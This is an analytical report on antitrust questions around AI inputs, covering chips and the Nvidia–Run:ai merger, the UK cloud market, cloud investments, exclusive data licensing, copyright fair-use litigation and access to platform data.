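The Commission has defined a chip market around software compatibility. Its 2009 decision against Intel, which the European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) recounts, defined the market as x86 processors, a family of chips that run the same software. A complainant might similarly propose a market for chips that run CUDA. But AMD also made x86 processors, whereas a CUDA market would contain little besides Nvidia's own products. The complainant would need strong evidence that hardly any customers would rewrite their code after a small price rise, and Anthropic's use of other chips suggests that the largest customers might.

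### Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

The Commission examined Nvidia's position when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that makes GPU orchestration software. This software assigns jobs to GPUs so that expensive chips do not sit idle. Run:ai's revenue was too small for the deal to need EU approval, but the Italian authority used its power to call in small mergers and then asked the Commission to take the case.

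EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* explains that the Commission looked at two markets, one for orchestration software and one for discrete data-centre GPUs, which are separate from a computer's main processor. The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in the worldwide market for these GPUs. Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete with each other, but their products had to work together.

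The possible harm had two steps. Nvidia might first have made its GPUs work badly with other companies' orchestration software, which would have pushed customers towards Run:ai. It might then have made Run:ai's software work badly with other companies' chips, so customers who relied on Run:ai would have found it harder to leave Nvidia.

The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024 because it expected neither step to work. Customers already used many tools that kept Nvidia's GPUs compatible with other orchestration software, and Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. Run:ai also had a weak position in its own market. Its customers could choose similar products or write the software themselves.

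ARTICLE 19 and its allies had asked for a full investigation because they feared that Nvidia would bundle Run:ai's software with its own chips and add "an additional barrier around its chip empire". But Run:ai had supported only Nvidia's GPUs before the deal, according to *Summary of Key Developments*, a bulletin from Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Run:ai. The merger therefore took nothing away from customers who used other chips. The campaigners' worry fits better with what might have happened later, since an independent Run:ai could have added support for AMD's chips and made it easier for customers to mix them with Nvidia's.

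The Commission had been stricter in 2023, when the chip maker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of several. Broadcom had only one competitor in a type of adapter that connects servers to storage, and it had to promise that other hardware makers would keep the technical access they needed to work with VMware's software. The different outcome is reasonable because customers choosing orchestration software had more options.

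The Run:ai decision leaves open how strongly CUDA ties customers to Nvidia, because other companies' orchestration software can work well on Nvidia's GPUs even if a developer's CUDA code does not run on other makers' GPUs. The European Union has since begun preliminary investigations into cloud computing and specialised AI chips, including GPUs and TPUs. The OECD reported in November 2025 that several authorities had launched investigations into the companies that design such chips.

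### How the CMA divided the cloud

Cloud companies sell much more than AI computing. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) defined two markets, each covering the UK and the European Economic Area. One is for infrastructure services, which provide basic processing, storage and networking. The other is for platform services, which provide tools for building and running applications.

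| Share in 2024 | Infrastructure services | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Even at the bottom of these ranges, the three companies' shares give the infrastructure market an HHI of 1,825, just above the American threshold for mergers. More companies sell platform services, but the CMA thought they put little pressure on infrastructure prices because they depend on infrastructure themselves. If Amazon raised its prices, a company that runs a database service on Amazon's servers would pay more, so its customers could not avoid the increase.

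Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Providers charge customers egress fees for moving data out, and their services differ enough that customers have to adapt their software and retrain staff. Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. The CMA concluded that both had significant market power.

It also objected to Microsoft's software licences. Amazon and Google need products such as Windows Server for some of their cloud customers, and Microsoft sometimes charged them more for a product than it charged its own cloud customers.

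The CMA found that renting GPUs and similar chips, which it called "accelerated compute", was not a substitute for other infrastructure services. A retailer moving its payroll to the cloud, for example, needs ordinary processors and storage, and a cluster of GPUs would be an expensive way to run it. Few customers rented accelerated compute, and most of those that did developed AI models. AI had only a limited effect on which cloud provider customers chose, though the CMA expected it to become more important.

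*The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK*, an earlier commentary from the GW Competition & Innovation Lab, objected that the CMA had left accelerated compute out of its analysis and so missed a major shift in the industry. The CMA's final decision does discuss accelerated compute. The objection also confuses how competition may develop with which products are substitutes now. Huge investment in GPUs may change which cloud company is strongest in ten years, but it doesn't make a GPU a substitute for a payroll server today.

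The CMA's reasoning means its market shares are of little use in a case about AI developers. An analyst would need a separate candidate market for renting large clusters of AI chips, with shares based on the capacity available to outside customers. Specialists such as CoreWeave would have a larger share of that market than of general cloud services, though the CMA found that smaller cloud companies were much weaker than Microsoft, Amazon and Google in AI computing. The market might also cover a wider geographic area, because a training run can take place far from the developer's customers, wherever there is enough electricity and export rules allow the chips.

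### What followed in the UK and the EU

The CMA's investigators recommended in July 2025 that it consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it write rules for each company's conduct. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those cases for the time being, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. It announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software instead. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market* reports that the CMA also accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services.

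The software investigation could address the complaint about Microsoft's licences. It would do less about Amazon's market power, which does not depend on Microsoft's software. Voluntary commitments can bring changes sooner than a long investigation, but the CMA has less power to enforce them than it would have to enforce requirements on a company with strategic market status.

The European Commission opened two investigations in November 2025 into whether the Digital Markets Act should apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The EU's Data Act is due to ban charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027. The ban may help companies with a lot of stored data, but egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, are a small part of the cost of switching for a developer that has to adapt its training software to different chips.

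### Investment that returns as cloud spending

A developer may also be tied to a cloud company that invests in it. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up, which promises to spend the money on that company's computing. If the computing costs $500 million to provide, the cloud company gets $1 billion of shares for $500 million. An investor without a cloud business could not match those terms. The advantage disappears if the cloud company is short of chips, because it could have rented the same chips to someone else for $1 billion.

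The promise also makes it harder for another cloud company to win the start-up's business. If the start-up needs $1 billion of computing a year and has committed to buy $800 million of it from its investor, a competitor that offers a 20% discount can win only the remaining $200 million. To win more, it would have to charge almost nothing, because the start-up must pay the $800 million whether or not it uses the computing. If the start-up also adapts its software to the investor's chips, it may stay with the investor after the commitment ends.

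The CMA found that ordinary committed-spend agreements did not harm competition, because other cloud companies could profitably compete against them. It also found no current harm from cloud credits, which give customers free or discounted use, but thought they could become a problem if they grew. These findings concern cloud customers in general and apply less well to a developer whose largest shareholder is also its main supplier. The FTC's study of AI partnerships found that developers had committed to spend much of the money invested in them on services from the cloud company that invested it.

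Later deals make it harder to argue that such investments lock developers in. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and then kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, and within days OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. In November 2025, Anthropic, whose largest cloud investor had been Amazon, committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which was also investing in Anthropic.

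Growth explains part of this. If the start-up in the example needed $4 billion of computing the next year, its $800 million commitment would cover only a fifth, and competitors could bid for the rest. But OpenAI and Anthropic had far more bargaining power than most start-ups. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft in the agreement that ended the right of first refusal. These deals gave other cloud companies a chance to supply the leading developers, but also reserved a great deal of capacity that smaller developers might have wanted.

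### When one developer's computing is another's shortage

Several developers can use the same archive unless one of them has an exclusive license, but a chip that is training OpenAI's next model cannot serve another developer at the same time. Suppose cloud companies will have 100 units of AI computing to rent next year, and established developers have reserved 80. Everyone else has to compete for the other 20, even if none of the contracts are exclusive.

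A developer that reserves computing capacity may need it, so an authority has to distinguish ordinary demand from an attempt to exclude rivals. One sign of exclusion would be that the developer leaves much of its reserved capacity idle and refuses to let others rent it. That would be expensive because chips lose value quickly, whereas an exclusive right to an archive costs nothing to leave unused once the developer has paid for it.

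Shortages of computing are also easier to end than shortages of data, because companies can make more chips and build more data centres but cannot recreate a newspaper's archive from the 1970s. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The OECD also notes that chip production responds slowly to demand and that electricity supply can hold back new data centres. A long computing contract may therefore shut rivals out for a few years, whereas an exclusive data licence may do so for as long as it lasts.

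BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, sees the scale of investment as a sign of strong competition and warns that early enforcement could discourage this investment. The spending will relieve shortages, but much of it comes from companies that already lead the cloud market. The CMA warned that their investment, while it may benefit customers, may also deter new competitors.

A shortage also distorts the price test. If a cloud company has a waiting list, it can raise its price by 5%, lose a tenth of its customers and immediately replace them with others from the list. Its sales do not fall, so even a single provider would count as a relevant market. Prices would rise during a shortage even if dozens of companies competed, so high prices are weak evidence of market power. An analyst could repeat the test for the date when new capacity is due to open. This may produce a wider market,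 but a start-up could run out of money before then.

Competition authorities from the G7 countries discussed these inputs in Paris on 4 December 2026. G7 digital ministers had said in May that the summit would cover computing power, data, energy and talent. The Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces the meeting but reports no conclusions. Japan's authority had warned a year earlier that a company with a strong position in computing or data could break Japanese law by restricting access, if rivals then struggled to find another supplier. The European Union had also warned that a company might sell computing to its competitors at prices that left them no room for profit.

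## Testing whether a data licensing deal shuts out rivals

A publisher can license the same archive to every developer unless a contract stops it. Such a contract may cause foreclosure, which means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete. To find out, an analyst reads the terms and works out how much of the relevant market they cover. The analyst then asks whether the developer that signed the contract could shut rivals out, whether it would gain from doing so, and how this would affect customers.

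### Reading the contract

The most obvious term to look for is exclusivity, and its scope matters. A publisher may promise to license no other AI developer, or only to withhold its archive from a few named rivals. The promise may also cover a single use, such as training, and leave the publisher free to sell recent articles to chatbots that look up the news before answering.

A one-year exclusive deal would be short in most industries, but new AI models replace old ones so quickly that a developer shut out for a year may miss several generations. An old archive is still nearly as useful when the exclusivity ends, while year-old news is of little use to a chatbot that reports current events.

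A most-favoured-customer clause can have a similar effect without forbidding any sale. It entitles a developer to any lower price the data owner later gives another buyer. Suppose a publisher receives $50 million from a large developer under such a clause, and a start-up offers $1 million for the same archive. Accepting would bring in $1 million but require a $49 million refund to the large developer, so the publisher would refuse. If the clause compares prices per user instead of total fees, the publisher could accept $1 million from a start-up with a fiftieth of the large developer's users without owing a refund. These clauses can also help a market start, because an early buyer has less reason to wait for the price to fall.

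Early access matters mainly for news. Getting an election result an hour early may be valuable to a chatbot, but it has no value for pretraining. Payment in kind is harder for small developers to match, because a start-up with enough cash to license the data would still have no cloud service to offer. According to Radsch, Reddit's licences also committed the company to using Google's Vertex AI cloud service and made OpenAI an advertising partner.

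### What is known about the deals

Few developers or publishers disclose their contracts, and commentators disagree about how many are exclusive. The law professor Kristelia García writes in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that leading developers have bought exclusive access to archives, citing OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press (AP) and News Corp. Reddit sells the same posts to Google, so its deal with OpenAI was not exclusive. AP agreed in 2025 to supply Google's Gemini with a live news feed, but a feed is a different product from an archive, so that agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI's access to AP's archive is exclusive.

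The table lists some of the main deals, with prices mostly from press reports. The companies announced the length of the Shutterstock deal and the terms of the Informa deal, and Reddit disclosed in its share prospectus that its early data contracts ran for two to three years.

| Parties and date | Price | Length | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, July 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear; AP also supplies Google |
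| Shutterstock and OpenAI, July 2023 | Not disclosed | Six years | No; Google and Meta also have licences |
| Reddit and Google, early 2024 | $60 million, reportedly each year | Two to three years | No; OpenAI also has a licence |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Several years | No; Microsoft also has a licence |
| Informa and Microsoft, May 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then yearly payments | To 2027 | No |
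| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | $250 million in total | Five years | García calls it exclusive |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, November 2024 | $5,000 a book, shared with the author | Three years | Not disclosed |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Not disclosed |
| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Not disclosed | Three years | For the first year |
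| Wikimedia with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others, announced January 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |

The clearest example of exclusivity is Disney's deal with OpenAI, but that deal was mainly meant to let users of OpenAI's video tool, Sora, generate Disney characters, rather than to supply training data. The table therefore gives little support to García's view that exclusive deals dominate the market. Confidential contracts may still contain most-favoured-customer clauses or other terms that discourage sales to rivals, and an authority would have to demand copies to find out.

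### How much of the market a deal ties up

Suppose a publisher owns the only archive of decisions by maritime arbitrators, who privately settle disputes about ships and cargo. The archive contains 1 billion tokens, and a frontier developer buys an exclusive five-year licence to it. The deal ties up 100% of the relevant market if that market is maritime arbitration decisions, but 2% if it is all licensed legal text and totals 50 billion tokens.

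Both boundaries could pass the hypothetical monopolist test, so the analyst has to decide which one fits the alleged harm. A rival could train a model on the other 49 billion tokens and offer it to shipping lawyers. If they find it nearly as good, the 2% figure is the better guide. But if they reject it because it gets maritime questions wrong, the rival loses those customers despite the large supply of other legal text.

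Many small exclusive deals can together tie up a large share of the market. A developer with exclusive licences to ten archives, each with 4% of the market, has tied up 40%. If the licences last five years and two expire each year, rivals can bid for 8% of the market annually. Non-exclusive licences add nothing to the total because the owners can still sell to others. A company reported to have "locked up" half of the world's news may only hold non-exclusive licences to it.

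### Ability, incentive and effect

The developer can shut rivals out only if they have no good alternative to the archive. Rivals may already hold copies of the articles, or may be able to crawl them lawfully or generate synthetic text that serves the same purpose. Copyright law is therefore part of this step, because an exclusive training licence is worth little if every other developer is allowed to train on the same public pages for free.

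The incentive to sign an exclusive deal depends on whether exclusivity is worth more to the developer than access is worth to its rivals. Suppose an established developer earns $500 million a year if a start-up can also use an archive, and the start-up earns $100 million. If the established developer has the archive to itself, it faces less competition and earns $650 million. It would pay up to $150 million extra for exclusivity, while the start-up would pay at most $100 million for access. If the developer pays the publisher an extra $120 million to turn the start-up away, both are better off, but customers pay higher prices.

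This result changes if the archive has substitutes. If there were five equally good archives and the start-up needed only one, the established developer would have to buy exclusivity from all five owners. Each could demand close to $100 million, because an owner who held out would become the start-up's only supplier. The developer would pay nearly $500 million to gain $150 million, so it would probably not try.

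An authority could measure the deal's effect by comparing customers who depend on the archive with similar customers who do not. In the shipping example, it might check whether AI tools for maritime lawyers rose more in price or improved more slowly after the deal than tools for property lawyers. It would also look for benefits from the deal. A library may have newspapers from the 1890s only on microfilm, and a developer might pay $5 million to scan them if it could use the scans first. Without that exclusivity, each developer might wait for another to pay.

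### The American and European rules

In the United States, a plaintiff can challenge an exclusive licence as an unreasonable agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act. If the developer has monopoly power, or is close to gaining it, section 2 may also apply. The Clayton Act's rule on exclusive dealing covers only goods, so it probably does not apply to a licence to use text.

Courts judge these deals under the rule of reason, which Abbott and Marar describe in three stages. The plaintiff first has to prove substantial harm to competition in a relevant market. The defendant can then show a benefit, such as newly scanned newspapers. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the parties could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way. For example, the contract might grant ten years of exclusivity when two would have paid for the scanning.

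The share of the market that a deal ties up matters most at the first stage. In *Tampa Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year contract in which a power company promised to buy coal for a plant from one supplier, because the coal was less than 1% of the relevant market. In *Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court said that a section 1 claim usually requires a share of roughly 40 or 50%, but that less may be enough under section 2. Judge Mehta found in 2024 that Google's exclusive distribution contracts covered about half of American search queries. Courts are also much less concerned about contracts that a party can end within a year.

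American judges would therefore probably uphold the maritime licence if they defined the market as all legal text, but examine it closely if they defined the market as maritime decisions. The developer's lawyers would spend most of their effort on how the market is defined.

EU law has two routes as well. The first, Article 101, applies to agreements by firms of any size. In *Delimitis* (1991), a case about a pub that had to buy its beer from one brewery, the Court of Justice held that judges should consider all similar contracts in the market together and ask whether a new brewer could still enter. The EU automatically exempts many supply agreements when neither side has more than 30% of its market. Agreements whose main purpose is to license copyright usually fall outside that exemption, so the parties must assess them individually.

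Article 102 applies only to dominant firms and is stricter on their exclusive deals. But since the 2017 *Intel* judgment, if a dominant firm offers evidence that its deals could not have excluded an equally efficient rival, the Commission must examine how much of the market they covered and how long they lasted. Under the Commission's 2009 enforcement guidance, exclusive supply deals are likely to be a problem when they tie up most of the efficient suppliers and the dominant firm's competitors cannot find others.

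A developer with a fifth of model sales would not normally be liable under Article 102 or for monopolisation under section 2, but Article 101 and section 1 could still apply to its licences.

### How a non-exclusive licence can still exclude

News Corp's deal averages $50 million a year. Five deals of that size would cost $250 million a year, which is 2.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 2.5 times revenue for an entrant that earns $100 million. If both firms sold tokens at $1 per million, the data would cost the large developer 2.5 cents per million tokens sold and the entrant $2.50.

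Christian Peukert, who writes for ProMarket, argues that licences create fixed costs that only a few developers can afford. Besides the fee, a developer needs specialists to negotiate the contract, audit its use of the material and fit the data into its systems. He adds that volume discounts and other preferential terms can have effects similar to those of exclusivity.

But a publisher has good reason to charge a small developer less. If the entrant can afford only $500,000, a publisher that turns it away usually loses $500,000 and gains nothing. The large bill excludes the entrant only if something prevents a lower price, such as a most-favoured-customer clause, the cost of negotiating with hundreds of small developers, or the publisher's fear that its largest customers would hear of the discount and demand the same.

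The fee structure also affects whether small rivals can afford a licence. Dotdash Meredith, since renamed People Inc., described its OpenAI licence as "all-you-can-eat" and its later one with Microsoft as "a la carte", meaning that Microsoft pays for what it uses. Small developers can afford pay-per-use more easily because the bill grows with their business. It suits articles that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, but is harder to apply to pretraining, where the developer uses the whole archive before the model has any customers.

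Paying a high price does not break antitrust law, even if rivals cannot afford it. A plaintiff would need evidence that the large developer had arranged for its rivals to pay that price. In *Pennington* (1965), large mining companies and a union allegedly targeted small coal companies by agreeing to impose high wages across the industry. The US Supreme Court held that the union would lose its antitrust immunity if it had made such an agreement. A developer that persuaded publishers to charge every competitor $50 million might face a similar claim.

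### Who has to pay under copyright law

These costs depend on whether developers need permission to train. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (September 2026) argues that training on written works is fair use, the American copyright exception that permits some copying without a licence. The Department warns that a contrary ruling could give the largest companies "an oligopoly on LLM training due to licensing entry barriers".

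The warning is plausible for bulk text, where an entrant would need thousands of licences if training were not fair use. But the US Department of Justice takes no position on whether entrants could afford a licensing system, and the number excluded depends heavily on that. It also accepts that publishers could still sell access to paywalled and real-time material if training were fair use. A victory for OpenAI would spare entrants licence fees for text they can already obtain lawfully, but it would not give them access to closed archives.

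*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a map of lawsuits, counted 138 against AI companies in late August. Contreras (2026) compares the first three fair-use decisions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented their case badly. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the developer lost.

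*Ross* is the most useful of the three for an antitrust analyst because it was a dispute between competitors. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, sold a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it. A contractor had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise points of law, to write Ross's training examples. In September 2026 an appeals court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

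Ross had shut its platform five years earlier, in 2021, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Legal uncertainty can therefore drive out an entrant long before a court decides who has to pay, while an established company can keep selling its product during the case.

The ruling's reach is disputed. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary is narrower, and Ross's program only found passages in judicial opinions and wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in other cases. The judges stressed that they were not deciding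 a case about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

If other courts adopted the broad reading, large developers could raise their rivals' costs simply by signing licences. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that the trial judge in *Ross* had already counted the potential market for training data against the start-up. Every deal between OpenAI and a publisher is evidence that such a market exists, so it could weaken an entrant's claim to fair use. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rejected this kind of argument. An owner loses a licence fee only if the law entitles it to one, so the lost fee cannot by itself show that the copying was unlawful.

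The New York Times case could provide an answer for chatbots. OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of publishers all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) notes that a ruling for the newspaper could upset the industry's business models, and one for OpenAI could weaken publishers' ability to charge.

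Settlements show what large developers can afford, but they are a poor guide to what an entrant must pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*, which Mills reports was approved in July 2026, came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. It covers past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. The judge had held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. On that ruling, an entrant could avoid pirated copies and buy half a million used books for $5 million, at $10 each, plus the cost of scanning.

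In the EU, an exception for text and data mining lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Publishers and developers disagree about whether it covers training AI models. The Court of Justice's first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's articles and the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser recommends that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on those articles. In case the Court does answer them, he treats training as copying but sees no conflict between the exception and the normal exploitation of the works.

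If the judges adopt that view, an entrant could train without charge on pages whose owners have not opted out, but would still need licences from publishers that have. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the Advocate General's separate view that chatbots can infringe publishers' rights by retrieving and reusing articles in real time. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, identifies the two risks as answers that let readers skip the article and scraping past a paywall. Facts remain free to use. The opinion does not bind the Court, but under it a European entrant might train cheaply and then have to pay to use current news in its answers.

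British law is stricter on paper, because its exception for text mining covers only non-commercial research. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, the High Court did not decide whether training infringes copyright, because Getty had dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The court held that a model which does not store copies of the pictures is not an infringing copy, and gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. Under that ruling, a developer that trained abroad could sell its model in Britain without a British training licence. British law would mainly burden developers that train in Britain, which may include local start-ups.

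### Standard licences or ordinary enforcement

García and Peukert both want legislation to keep data available to small developers, but their proposals address different problems. García would let a publisher license its material exclusively for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could use the material without the publisher's consent by paying a rate set by law. She would set the rate somewhat below what an efficient negotiation would produce, so that publishers have a reason to make ordinary deals instead.

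Her proposal would work well for an old archive, since six months is a short wait. For news, a series of six-month periods might protect exclusivity for as long as the articles had much value. A larger problem is that only an exclusive deal triggers the licence, so the proposal would not help a start-up that cannot afford an available non-exclusive licence. Judging by the known deals, unaffordable licences seem to be a more common problem than exclusive ones.

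Peukert's proposal addresses affordability by charging larger developers more. A public authority or collecting society would offer every developer a blanket licence to train on copyrighted web material, and an official body would set the fees. If the fee were 2.5% of revenue, a developer earning $10 billion would pay $250 million and one earning $20 million would pay $500,000. The official body would need another way to set fees for developers that give away open-weight models, since they may have many users and almost no revenue.

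A statutory licence would help entrants only where they would otherwise need permission to use the data. It could save them from negotiating thousands of contracts if American courts decide that training is not fair use, but if the courts decide that it is, a compulsory fee would make entry more expensive. It therefore makes sense to settle the copyright question before creating a licence, or to address both in one law.

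Collecting societies could offer a voluntary version sooner. Peukert says that the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany have begun to offer licences for some AI uses. He discloses that he is a member of VG WORT. The US Department of Justice reports that President Trump has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing without deciding when a licence is required.

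Joint selling normally looks like a cartel, but in 1979 the US Supreme Court held that music societies' blanket licences were not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no radio station could negotiate separately for every song. The same reasoning applies to a developer that needs text from a million websites. A joint licence can also be cheaper than separate ones when the works are complements. Joint selling is harder to justify for five large newspapers, because a developer could easily approach each one and play them off against each other.

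Abbott and Marar prefer to rely on existing antitrust law and to act only when there is evidence of harm. They argue that forcing firms to share data reduces the incentive to collect it. That argument is stronger against free sharing than against a paid licence, which still earns the owner something from each new user. Their warning that officials may misjudge a fast-changing market is more convincing. For example, a fee that looked fair for pretraining in 2024 might be far too high once developers had learned to get the same results with less text.

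García thinks courts act too late in antitrust cases to save start-ups, and cites the FTC's long case against Meta. Abbott and Marar, by contrast, worry that years of litigation deter companies from deals that would have helped customers. Ross supports García's general point about delay, although it was a copyright case. An authority could reduce the delay for exclusive licences by requiring the largest developers to report them when they sign, which would be little burden if such deals are rare.

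Publishers want to be paid, and their interests differ from those of both groups of developers. A fair-use victory that helped start-ups would deprive publishers of much of their income from training. A licence with a low official rate would at least pay small publishers that no developer has approached. A large publisher might earn more from private deals, and more still from an exclusive one if its archive has no close substitute. If lower fees led publishers to hire fewer reporters or put more work behind paywalls, later developers would have less to train on. Any official rate therefore has to be high enough to keep new work coming, and nobody has yet published good evidence of what that rate would be.

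### Exclusive audio licences in China

China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), has used merger control to restrict exclusive content licences. In May 2026 it allowed Tencent to buy Ximalaya, a podcast and audiobook platform, subject to conditions. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) explains that SAMR defined a market for online audio platforms, separate from music. The merged company would have about 45 to 55% of that market, and the number of close competitors would fall from four to three.

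Ximalaya already had exclusive licences for some high-quality audio. SAMR feared that the merged company would use its greater bargaining power over copyright owners to obtain more exclusive deals, making it harder for competitors to enter the market. It thought AI reduced this risk somewhat by making audio cheaper to produce. The merged company cannot sign new exclusive licences or stop creators from distributing their work on other platforms, and it must end its existing exclusive licences within a set period. After five years, it can ask SAMR to lift these conditions.

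The 45 to 55% figure is the platforms' share of the audio market, not the share of audio under exclusive licence, so it cannot be compared directly with the 40 or 50% in American exclusive dealing cases. SAMR also did not have to prove that the existing licences were illegal, because it was deciding whether to allow a merger. An authority has no merger to review when OpenAI signs a contract with an independent publisher.

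Audio platforms also depend more on particular works than most AI developers do. A listener who wants one author's latest audiobook will not accept a different book, while a model can learn to write from many different newspapers. The Chinese conditions are more relevant to a chatbot that needs one publisher's live reporting, or to an AI legal assistant that needs an archive only one supplier has.

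## Assessing data that large platforms keep for themselves

A licence helps a new developer only if the owner is willing to sell. Google keeps most of its data on what people search for and click on to itself, and YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to train models on its videos. Platforms may also take data from suppliers who can't realistically refuse, as publishers say Google does when it uses their articles to write AI answers. Rivals without search data want access to it, while publishers want to be able to refuse or charge for the use of their articles.

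### When a firm must share what it owns

Even a dominant firm is normally free to choose whom it deals with, but a court or authority may order it to share an essential facility, which is an input indispensable to rivals.

American courts rarely apply that exception. In *Trinko* (2004), Verizon had been slow to connect rivals to its telephone network, and a customer of one rival sued. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forced sharing discourages investment by both the owner and its rivals, who can borrow instead of building. It also doubted that judges could set the right price for access, and noted that it had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine.

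Plaintiffs do better if their case resembles *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of a fourth and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full price, apparently giving up money to hurt that rival. A platform that suddenly cancelled a paid data licence would therefore run more risk of antitrust liability than one that had never sold its data. A general policy of not helping competitors is lawful, and in 2021 Judge Boasberg dismissed on that ground a claim by a group of states that Facebook had unlawfully cut rival apps off from its platform.

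EU law is slightly more open to such claims. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm requesting access, has no objective justification and concerns something indispensable. The newspaper could use the post or kiosks instead. It also had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher as large as the existing network's owner. Where intellectual property protects the input, the refusal must usually also block a new product that customers want. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters lost because they refused to license their programme listings to a weekly television guide.

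The Court narrowed *Bronner* in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, which lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an Italian app for electric-car charging. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant firm built its platform for other companies to use as well. Access only had to make the app more attractive to drivers. Google could still refuse if access threatened security or was technically impossible, and it could charge a fair price.

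### Could a rival build or buy a substitute?

Google's search index, its catalogue of web pages, appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. Size alone does not make it indispensable, because Microsoft has built its own index. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) describes the European Commission's July 2026 decision on Google's search data, which mentions an unnamed company that is building an index to handle about 80% of its traffic and would buy results for the rest. Crawling is harder for newcomers, since nearly every site admits Google's crawler but many large sites admit only a few others.

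A demand for access to Google's index would probably fail under *Bronner*. A demand for the results that Google already sells to other search services might be more likely to succeed, because Google offers that product to outside companies, as it did with Android Auto.

The *Bronner* benchmark, which is based on a rival as large as the incumbent, works badly for records of clicks and queries. A second search engine as large as Google would collect similar records automatically, so in theory a rival could always reproduce them. The obstacle is attracting that many users.

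As text, YouTube's transcripts are less important than their fame suggests. A million hours of speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. A rival can also license videos from their creators, who usually keep the copyright. In early 2025 developers were reportedly paying creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage. At those prices a million hours would cost $60 million to $240 million, which a frontier developer could afford but most start-ups could not. A developer of video models has a stronger case that it needs YouTube's data, because it needs pictures and sound in far greater quantities and YouTube's collection has no close equal.

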